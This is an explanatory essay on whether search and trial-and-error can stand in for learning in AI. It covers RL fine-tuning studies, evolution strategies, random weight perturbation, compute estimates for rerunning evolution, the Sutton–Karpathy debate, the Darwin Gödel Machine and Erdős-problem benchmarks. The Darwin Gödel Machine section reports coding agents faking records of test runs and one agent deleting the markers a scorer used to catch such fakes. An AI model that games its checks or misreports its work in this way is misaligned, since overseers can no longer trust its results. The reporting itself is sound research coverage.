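### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out what training had added to a model by giving parts of what it had gained to the base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested both the base and trained models on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

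The researchers then built a hybrid of the two models. At each step, a program compared the models' most probable next tokens, given the solution so far. If these were the same, the base model chose the next token as usual. If they differed, the program used the trained model's choice, which happened for about 4 per cent of tokens. The hybrid scored 18.4 per cent, recovering about nine tenths of the improvement from training.

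The small share of borrowed tokens understates their influence, because the base model continues from the text already written. The hybrid's solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's. In one, the base model would have put a section heading after a total, but the trained model supplied "Wait", and the solution went on to check for double-counting. Verma found a similar concentration in the Qwen3-14B run, where half of the total change in token probabilities fell on the 5 per cent of tokens where the base model had been least certain.

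Some of the gain was easy to reproduce. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and starting the base model's answers with this word raised its pass@1 from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent. The rest was harder to reproduce. A rule that made the base model write "Wait" at certain points cut its score to 4.5 per cent, perhaps because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. When the program kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models differed, the score was only 14.7 per cent, which suggests that the trained model's particular choices of token mattered.

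Zhang and colleagues also compared the three with more attempts, in a separate and larger run:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained one by 256 attempts, as expected from Yue's results. But the hybrid does better than the trained model at that point, by 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the interval for that difference includes zero. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern. The hybrid is useful for diagnosis, but solving problems with it takes a lot of compute because it has to run both models at every step.

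The trained model had learned choices that help solve more problems, but training had also made its solutions more alike, which may have hidden the benefit when it had many attempts. A low pass@256 after training therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. Zhang and colleagues point out that their results also don't show that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced. The base model evidently had most of the skills it needed for these problems. But knowing when to stop and check for double-counting is part of being good at mathematics, so choosing better when to use old skills seems to deserve some credit as an ability.

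### Evolution strategies with only 30 copies

Evolution strategies vary the model's parameters, while reinforcement learning of this kind varies its answers. Most researchers thought that varying the parameters would be hopeless for a model with billions of them. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried it on seven models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They used 30 randomly altered copies of the model in each round, whereas Salimans and colleagues had used about 10,000 for much smaller networks.

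The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. With the same number of scored attempts, evolution strategies improved accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while neither PPO nor GRPO got it above 0.5 per cent. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout but adjusted the reinforcement-learning settings for each model, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

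Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give shorter answers, with a reward that depended only on length. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised them for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of similar models, so a trick that stops working after small changes to the parameters gets a low average score. This explanation is reasonable, but the reward was very simple, and tricks that survive small changes would still score well.

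In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points. The two teams' results on Countdown suggest that much of evolution strategies' original advantage came from a weak GRPO baseline. With Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO scored 14.5 per cent in Qiu's tests and 37.6 in Abdi's, while evolution strategies scored 16.8 and 15.2. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO scored 14.8 per cent in Qiu's tests and 56.4 in Abdi's, where it narrowly beat evolution strategies. Abdi and colleagues think the difference may come from how each team programmed GRPO, chose its settings or scored the answers.

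Still, 30 copies come surprisingly close, perhaps because only a few directions of change affect the score much. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) cite work by Liang and colleagues that found this in language models, and a study in which changing just 13 parameters was enough to teach a model mathematical reasoning. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives the same reason for the success of small populations.

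Random parameter changes that make no difference to Countdown scores still accumulate, however, and some of them could damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B gradually got worse at HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while evolution strategies trained it on Countdown. Its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after Countdown scores had stopped improving, and ended about 10 per cent below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed about the same. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters roughly a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

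Forgetting is a concern for anyone who wants to keep training a model on new tasks, but the researchers measured it in only one model, with one older ability and a population of 30. Qiu and colleagues' experiment with short answers provides conflicting evidence, since evolution strategies changed that model's behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward. However, they used a larger model and measured changes in its answer probabilities rather than its performance on another task. Larger populations would also reduce the random drift, but they would require more computation.

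Evolution strategies can use any score, however complicated the procedure that produces it. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a factual question in one conversation and, in another, whether it knew the answer. The score depended on both replies. Qwen2.5-3B's error rate on questions it claimed it could answer fell from 54 per cent before training to 30 per cent after. Qiu and two of his co-authors worked on this study, so it is not independent support for the method.

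### Random guessing around a trained model

Gan and Isola simplified the search much further. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a trained model, scores each one on a small set of examples and keeps the best 50, which then answer new questions by majority vote. There is only one round, so selection is not cumulative. Even so, RandOpt roughly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on many tasks with the same amount of training computation. However, RandOpt needs 50 times as much computation to answer a question, and the other methods also improve considerably with majority voting.

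RandOpt didn't work on models without pretraining, whose scores stayed near zero at every size. It also failed to improve a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters. On Countdown, the large gains began at about 1.5 billion parameters.

Gan and Isola explain this with "solution density", the probability that a random change improves the model's score by at least a given amount. If one change in 1,000 is good enough, 5,000 guesses have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in a trillion is good enough, the chance falls to about one in 200 million. Before pretraining, the model produces nonsense, and it still does after a random change. After pretraining, it already has most of what it needs to read a question, do arithmetic and write an answer, so a small change can slightly alter how it uses these abilities.

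Gan and Isola saw the same effect in a much simpler network that learned to continue curves. They tried 1,000 random changes to the network, looking for one that made it continue a straight line correctly. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect on the shape of its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different plausible continuations, and some were right. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so random changes had almost nothing to improve. They compare pretraining to the Baldwin effect that Hinton and Nowlan simulated, because pretraining finds a starting point from which the remaining search is short.

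Some of RandOpt's gains are less impressive than they look because they come from putting correct answers in the format that the test required. For one model on a set of school maths problems, this accounted for 19.0 percentage points, while solving problems that the model had previously got wrong accounted for 12.3.

Gan and Isola also found that most good changes helped with some tasks and harmed others. They concluded that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the improvements but doubt this explanation. They left the model's parameters alone and gave each version a fixed set of random preferences for some tokens over others. As before, they kept the 50 best versions and let them vote. They also tried voting alone, by asking the original model each question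 50 times with some randomness in its answers. These are the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Random parameter changes, selection and voting | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Random token preferences, selection and voting | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Voting alone | 92.1% | 77.7% |

Changing parameters and changing token preferences showed no clear difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task when both methods had the same number of guesses. Each method did better in three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to getting varied answers and combining them. Voting works if a model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, even if most of its answers are wrong. Selection matters more for weaker models, because without it,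 bad versions can win the vote.

Dufour and colleagues accept that useful specialists may exist near a trained model, but their explanation of these results doesn't need them. It also depends on pretraining, since voting can't help a model that almost never produces the right answer. Gan and Isola found that the benefits of more guesses and larger models eventually level off. They suspect that further gains would require moving far from the original parameters, where good changes may again be too rare to find by guessing.

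## Whether search is a route to general capability, and what it costs

Gan and Isola's random guesses help only near a model that pretraining has already made competent. Natural selection had no such starting point, yet it eventually produced people. Many researchers therefore take evolution as proof that search can produce general capability, and a few have tried to estimate how much computation repeating it would take.

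### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people could program an adult mind in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a quicker way, so he proposed programming a child's mind, which he hoped would be fairly simple, and then educating it. The first version would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would try another and see whether it did better. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the genes, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

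Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival is a slow way to measure advantages, and an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. The experimenter would therefore improve both how changes are tested and how they are proposed. Turing didn't estimate how much time this would save, and nobody since has found a good way to estimate it.

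### Were we just lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments from evolution. The first is that evolution produced intelligence without understanding, so intelligence can't be extremely hard to design, and engineers will probably manage it too, perhaps in a very different way. The second is that engineers could run evolution itself on a fast enough computer. Both assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

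We can't tell from our own existence how likely evolution is to produce intelligence. Anyone who wonders about this must live on a planet where it did, whether intelligence like ours evolves on almost every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence still counts as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You know this and find yourself in room 7.

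One view, the self-sampling assumption, is that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The other view adds the self-indication assumption, that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Before you saw the room number, tails was 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number cancels this out, leaving even odds.

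The self-indication assumption strongly supports the argument from evolution. It favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, and there are vastly more of them if intelligence evolves easily. This advantage is so large that it would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find this objectionable. The self-sampling assumption gives no such advantage, because every evolved observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are.

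### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Anyone who relies on self-sampling therefore needs evidence that can't be explained by luck in our own ancestry. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are also highly intelligent, and their lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

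These cases make it unlikely that the path from the first simple nervous systems to something like a crow required extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the path from a crow to a person, since no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This may be because the first species to reach it takes over, as people have. Octopus brains may also work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended much further, just as a chess program can play very well without being close to general capability. And all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the luck may have come earlier, when neurons evolved.

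Timing is another kind of evidence. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the successes, a lock that takes a million years on average will seem to have taken about as long as one that takes ten hours. In successful runs, the hard locks open at fairly even intervals over the hour, and the time left at the end is about as long as one of those intervals.

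Suppose intelligence needs n hard steps in order, each with an average wait longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the planets that succeed, the share that finish within a given fraction of the habitable time is

(time taken ÷ habitable time)ⁿ

Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which may remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, only about 21 per cent of the planets that succeeded would have done so this early, and with twenty steps only about 1 per cent, so there were probably not many hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that, on this model, at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

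The same model counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve, as the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983. If intelligence usually evolved in much less than four billion years, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the claim that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. That is reasonable, but it only shows that such a search can succeed in a few billion years with a planet's resources.

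### The cost of running evolution again

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI system that would transform the economy. One of her estimates assumed that training would take as much computation as evolution had used. She measured computation in floating-point operations, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers.

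She started the clock with the first animals that had neurons, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that our average ancestor was about as well equipped as a nematode, a tiny worm whose brain does perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. This gives

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

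Human brains add little to the total. Seven billion people, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do slightly less computation than the worms, and for most of the past there were far fewer people or none.

The institute Epoch AI tracks how much computation developers use to train models. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known in September 2025. Epoch AI put the figure at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026. Developers often keep these numbers secret, so there may have been larger ones. Rerunning evolution on Cotra's estimate would take about 200 trillion times as much:

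10⁴¹ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴

Epoch AI says the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take another 20 years to reach 10⁴¹, assuming someone could pay for it.

Cotra assumed, for the sake of argument, that engineers would search no more efficiently than natural selection, so this estimate isn't a lower limit on the computation needed for general capability. She didn't think it was the best guide, either. Shulman and Bostrom list many ways to search more efficiently. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Engineers can also supply a computer with electricity, so they don't need to evolve a way to digest food. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, such improvements could reduce the computation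 needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

The computation needed could also exceed Cotra's total. Shulman and Bostrom assume 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time for a billion years. At 1,000 operations a second per neuron, this comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, or 3,000 times Cotra's total, and a realistic model of a neuron would multiply that by at least another thousand. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through great luck, engineers might have to simulate many planets before it evolved on one.

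The estimates also count only the computation for brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that a simulated animal needs something to see, eat and run away from. He estimates that the computer game Minecraft needs about 500 billion operations a second. At Cotra's figure of 10,000 operations a second per worm, a Minecraft-sized world would have to hold 50 million worms before their brains took as much computation as the world itself. A supercomputer built only to simulate the atmosphere does 60 million billion operations a second, without simulating anything on the ground.

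However, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay suggests that the animals might only need to play simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would look much like nature. No one knows how simple that environment could be, so Sempere's objection adds more to the uncertainty of the evolution estimate than to its size. He says Cotra gave that estimate only 10 per cent of the weight in her final forecast.

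Another of her estimates counts only the computation a single brain does. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second will do about 10²⁴ by the age of 32, and Grok 4's training already used 500 times as much. So the computation needed looks out of reach if engineers must repeat evolution, but feasible if they only need to match what one brain does in a lifetime. But a newborn brain already has what evolution built into it, and the lifetime estimate leaves that out.

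### Do people need to repeat evolution's search?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has argued since 2021 that evolution is a poor model of how people will build general AI. He thinks evolution mostly produced a way of learning within a lifetime, whereas people can write a learning algorithm themselves and leave it to learn. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) suggested that natural selection shapes an animal's brain structure and learning rules, while gradient descent is itself a learning rule that people choose. Byrnes replied that this was basically correct.

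The size of the human genome gives Byrnes's view some support. Cotra puts the genome at about 750 million bytes, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 100 trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so genes can't specify them one by one. But a short rule can produce a lot of detailed structure, and Byrnes acknowledges that some psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, give inborn abilities a larger role than he does.

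The large language models of 2026 fit Byrnes's description fairly well. People chose the kind of network and the rule for adjusting it, and gradient descent produced most of the rest. Charlie Steiner, who answered the same question, added that the comparison with evolution could improve if future systems do much more learning about how to learn.

The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed doing this deliberately. In a 2019 paper on what he calls AI-generating algorithms, he argues that researchers who design each part of an intelligent system by hand may never find all the parts or work out how to combine them. He would instead use search to find the network's structure, the learning algorithm and a supply of suitable training tasks. His plan is close to Turing's, but Clune also wants to automate the experimenter's job.

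The same year, Clune, Lehman, Stanley and Rui Wang published POET, a program that invents tasks on a small scale. It evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, along with controllers for crossing them. If a controller from one course outperforms the current controller on another, POET transfers it there. POET solved some courses that evolution strategies could not solve when trained on them directly. This is good evidence that a varied series of tasks can help, as Minsky suspected, though the simulation had only a few kinds of obstacle, which people chose.

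Stanley and Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the steps towards an ambitious goal usually don't look like the goal, so an open-ended search that collects interesting results will often get further than one that aims at it. They give human intelligence as an example, since nobody could have bred people from flatworms by selecting the cleverest ones.

Shulman and Bostrom regard selection for things other than intelligence as waste, which an engineer could avoid to repeat evolution with less computation. If Stanley and Lehman are right, some of that apparent waste led to intelligence later, and a search that cut it out might fail. The maze experiments support them on deceptive problems, though novelty search did badly once the maze was open. By 2026 their idea was most visible in systems like AlphaEvolve, which keep varied archives but still use a score that people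 wrote.

### Sutton's case, and Karpathy's reply

The most influential argument for search comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which then lost to general methods that use more computation, namely search and learning. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat those designed to imitate how people think about the game.

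The history doesn't support blind trial and error, although Sutton's essay is sometimes read that way. Cotra mentions that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, evaluated positions partly with numbers tuned on thousands of games played by human masters. And learning has mostly meant gradient descent, which doesn't rely on guessing. Sutton's lesson is a reason to prefer methods that keep improving with more computation, but evolution from scratch needs so much computation that this advantage may not help for a long time.

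In "Reward Is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that gathers as much food as possible needs to see, remember where it hid nuts and deal with other squirrels. A single reward could therefore lead to many abilities without anyone specifying each one. The four researchers didn't claim to know how much experience this would take.

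Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single score isn't enough, because animals and people have several competing needs, and a system that maximises one score can be dangerous. A single score could in principle include all these needs, but someone would have to decide beforehand how to weigh them.

Turing had already raised a more practical difficulty. If rewards and punishments are the only way to communicate with a pupil, the information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to learn a long poem by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess. Turing wanted to teach the machine a language as well, so that it would need far fewer rewards and punishments. "Reward Is Enough" allows for this limit, since a learner can also pick up a great deal from what it observes, and reward only has to make observing worthwhile.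 But then how efficiently the learner uses its observations matters at least as much as the reward.

Developers train language models by Turing's second route, first on text and later with reward. Sutton thinks this is a mistake. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say and don't learn from what happens when they act. He said that they have no goal in the outside world to check their beliefs against, and that they stop learning once people start using them. He also said that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

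Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied a few days later that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run too soon after birth to have learned how through its own trial and error. Evolution supplied most of what it needed. Karpathy sees pretraining on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution that gives reinforcement learning a workable starting point. He thinks the result is less like an animal than like a ghost, made from the records people have left behind. But he shares some of Sutton's doubts, and thinks AI researchers may still have something to learn from animals.

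Karpathy's comparison helps explain how a model can do so much with a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ operations, because the model learns from text written by people whose brains evolution had already produced. Sutton's complaint that models stop learning is also fair, and it applies to most of the systems in this debate. It is easier to test whether a model trained on human text can go beyond its sources.

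### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), built by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, is the closest thing so far to a small version of Clune's plan. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost always impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it.

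The search starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus ordinary code that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. The agent looks at records of its failures, proposes an improvement to its own code and writes the new version. If the new agent still works, it goes into an archive with its test score. Any agent in the archive can be the next parent, but those with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen.

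After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent, and the score on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added better tools for editing files and had learned to try several fixes for a bug and choose among them. These changes also helped with other language models. Versions without an archive, or with an improver that never changed, did less well.

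These are large gains, but the language model never changed. The search improved how the agent used abilities the model already had, much as better tools might help a programmer. The agents also couldn't change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the test. So this is only partly self-improvement, and it doesn't show that the process could continue until it produced general capability. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

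The score could also be gamed, as is common with this kind of search. Some agents wrote fake records of having run software tests. When the researchers scored agents on how well they avoided this, one got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect fake records.

### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of whether a model can go beyond its sources, because no one has written down the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists more than a thousand of Erdős's problems, picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. He included only problems whose solutions would be worth publishing in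 a leading journal if a person had found them.

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. One such set is 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The researchers isolated the checker so that the model couldn't tamper with the result. Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. It could use mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 older papers, but not the internet.

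Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3 per cent success rate.

They also tried many of the problems again with Astra, often with more money or a different set-up. Altogether it solved five:

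| Problem | Subject | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose selections have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that need infinitely many colours, though their small parts almost need only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
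| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast the number of links can grow in networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000, including roughly $20,000 for the original run. Most of the other problems had two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and Astra solved none of them.

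Astra may have had some idea how to solve problems it failed, because turning an argument into Lean can be much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems, the proof took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to build up results that mathematicians can cite. The figures probably underestimate what the models can do in ordinary mathematics.

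Even so, the solved problems count against the strongest version of Sutton's criticism. A model that starts by imitating people can find things that people haven't. Bloom cautions that the solutions may mostly combine known methods in a new way, but human proofs often do that too. Bloom also cautions that mathematicians will need time to judge how original the solutions are.

### More attempts or a better model?

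The extra attempts solved surprisingly few new problems. Spending about $200,000 beyond the original run raised the total from two problems to five, or roughly $67,000 for each new one. Even that figure understates the cost, because Astra had already solved one of the three, problem 1, in the original run. That solution didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit. However, the researchers weren't trying to spend efficiently, and some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

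The results also suggest that problems differ widely in difficulty for a given model. Astra solved two of them every time but repeatedly failed to solve 56 others, in 172 attempts altogether. If its average success rate on those 56 had been 2 per cent, it would have had a 97 per cent chance of solving at least one. Astra might still solve some of them after a few hundred attempts, but others might need millions.

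A better model did make a difference. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while each of the other four models failed on both. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison, in which two successes against none could easily be chance. Any of the four would have been very unlucky to fail twice if it had been nearly as good as Astra at these problems. Each had only one attempt per problem, so a few more attempts might have found an answer, but they would have had to go much better than the first to match Astra's reliability.

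A simple calculation shows how much extra search it can take to make up for a weaker proposer. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model gets each right one time in ten. If the test accepts only a complete proof, the model will succeed on average once in 10 billion attempts. A model that gets each step right three times in ten will succeed about once in 170,000. The first model needs about 59,000 times as many attempts, even though the second is only three times as likely to get each step right.

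If a test can confirm each step as the model finds it, the first model needs about 100 tries in all and the second about 33, so the first can match the second with about three times as much search. How far search can replace a better model therefore depends heavily on the test and on whether the search can keep partial successes.

Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it leads to a proof of the conjecture, so a model could keep proving true but useless results forever. Human mathematicians often have a sense of which intermediate results are worth proving, and a model needs something similar to search efficiently.

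Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, tried to supply this by having a language model break a problem into smaller goals. Their system scores a partial solution by how many of these goals it meets. It also combines parts of different solutions, so it can reach answers that the model would almost never write in a single attempt. They report that the method helped on reasoning tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning had failed. On one set of questions, for example, standard GRPO training had reduced a small model's accuracy from 4.0 to 2.1 per cent.

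Combining solutions makes unusual answers more common, but not more likely to be right. Xu and colleagues use the smaller goals to select the good ones, and on many tasks a language model has to choose those goals. This works only if the model can recognise progress on a problem it can't yet solve. It may be able to do so for a puzzle with several clear stages, but there is less reason to expect this for a conjecture that mathematicians have been unable to settle for fifty years.

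Solutions to the Erdős problems soon came faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page which tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The low scores of early September are therefore a poor guide to what search with the best models can achieve. But the page doesn't give the cost of solutions found elsewhere, so we can't tell from it how much of the progress came from better models and how much from more attempts.

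Companies' own cost figures can also be hard to interpret, because a price for the solutions alone leaves out failed attempts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to solve ten other problems would have cost about $2,000, or $200 a problem. That is close to what Astra's cheaper successes cost in Epoch AI's tests, but those tests also included well over a hundred failures, which cost far more than the successes.

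## Whether trial and selection is itself intelligent

People who agree about what natural selection has produced can still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they define intelligence differently. They may judge a process by its results, by how few trials it needs, by whether it looks ahead, or by whether it understands what it is doing. Natural selection does extremely well if only results count, but fails completely if intelligence requires understanding.

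### Are species intelligent?

In *Are species intelligent?* (1990), the psychologist Jonathan Schull argued for judging intelligence by results. Researchers already call animals and computer programs intelligent when they process information and solve problems, and he argued that species do too. When hospitals start using a new antibiotic, for example, bacteria often evolve resistance within a few years. A chemist who worked out how to do that would get credit for solving a hard problem, and it seems arbitrary to deny the bacteria any credit just because they have no brain.

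Schull compared species with animals using Sewall Wright's idea of an adaptive landscape, a map on which the height of each point is the fitness of one combination of genes. A population tends to climb the nearest hill, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. Wright thought a species made up of many small groups could do better, because one group might cross a valley by chance, climb a higher hill and then spread. Individual learning can also help, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. Schull thought that, with several such processes working together, species compare very favourably with intelligent animals.

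The journal also published replies from other researchers, including Elisabeth Lloyd, who objected in her title to "neo-Darwinian straw men", and James Kalat, who called his reply "Analogy without homology". Homology is a likeness that comes from shared ancestry, such as the one between a bat's wing and a human arm, while the wings of bats and flies are only analogous. Schull called his response "Not a yes or no question", which seems right. An analogy is enough if all that matters is what a thing can do, since bats and flies both fly. But it gives no reason to expect that a species has anything like an animal's memory or beliefs.

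The biologist Michael Levin has applied a similar standard to cells and tissues as well as animals. He borrows William James's idea that intelligence is the ability to reach the same goal by different means. Researchers in his laboratory produced tadpoles whose eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, the organs moved along unusual routes and mostly ended up where they should be.

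For Levin, this means that natural selection does not work on passive material. A mutation that puts a tadpole's mouth slightly out of place need not be fatal, because the tissues can correct the error. Any benefits of the mutation then have a chance to spread. In *What Does Evolution Make?* (2025), Benedikt Hartl and Levin compare the genome to a compressed description that developing cells have to interpret, rather than to a blueprint.

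These experiments are better evidence that embryos can reach the same goal by different means than that evolution can. A tadpole's eye tends to move back if someone moves it, but natural selection doesn't work to restore the eyes that cave fish lose over many generations in the dark. Sight is a goal only in biologists' descriptions of the results, even though eyes have evolved separately many times, which looks like reaching the same goal by different means.

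### A machine with every answer in advance

Even perfect results may not show that a process is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. A team of clever programmers has written down every sensible conversation that would fit into this time. After each remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

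Nobody could build this machine. If a person makes 20 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 sentences, there are 10⁶⁰ possible series of remarks, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a definition under which anything that can always reply sensibly is intelligent. His machine meets that definition, yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

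Block also gives an example that someone could try. A man plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He plays brilliantly in both games, but his moves are no evidence that he is good at chess.

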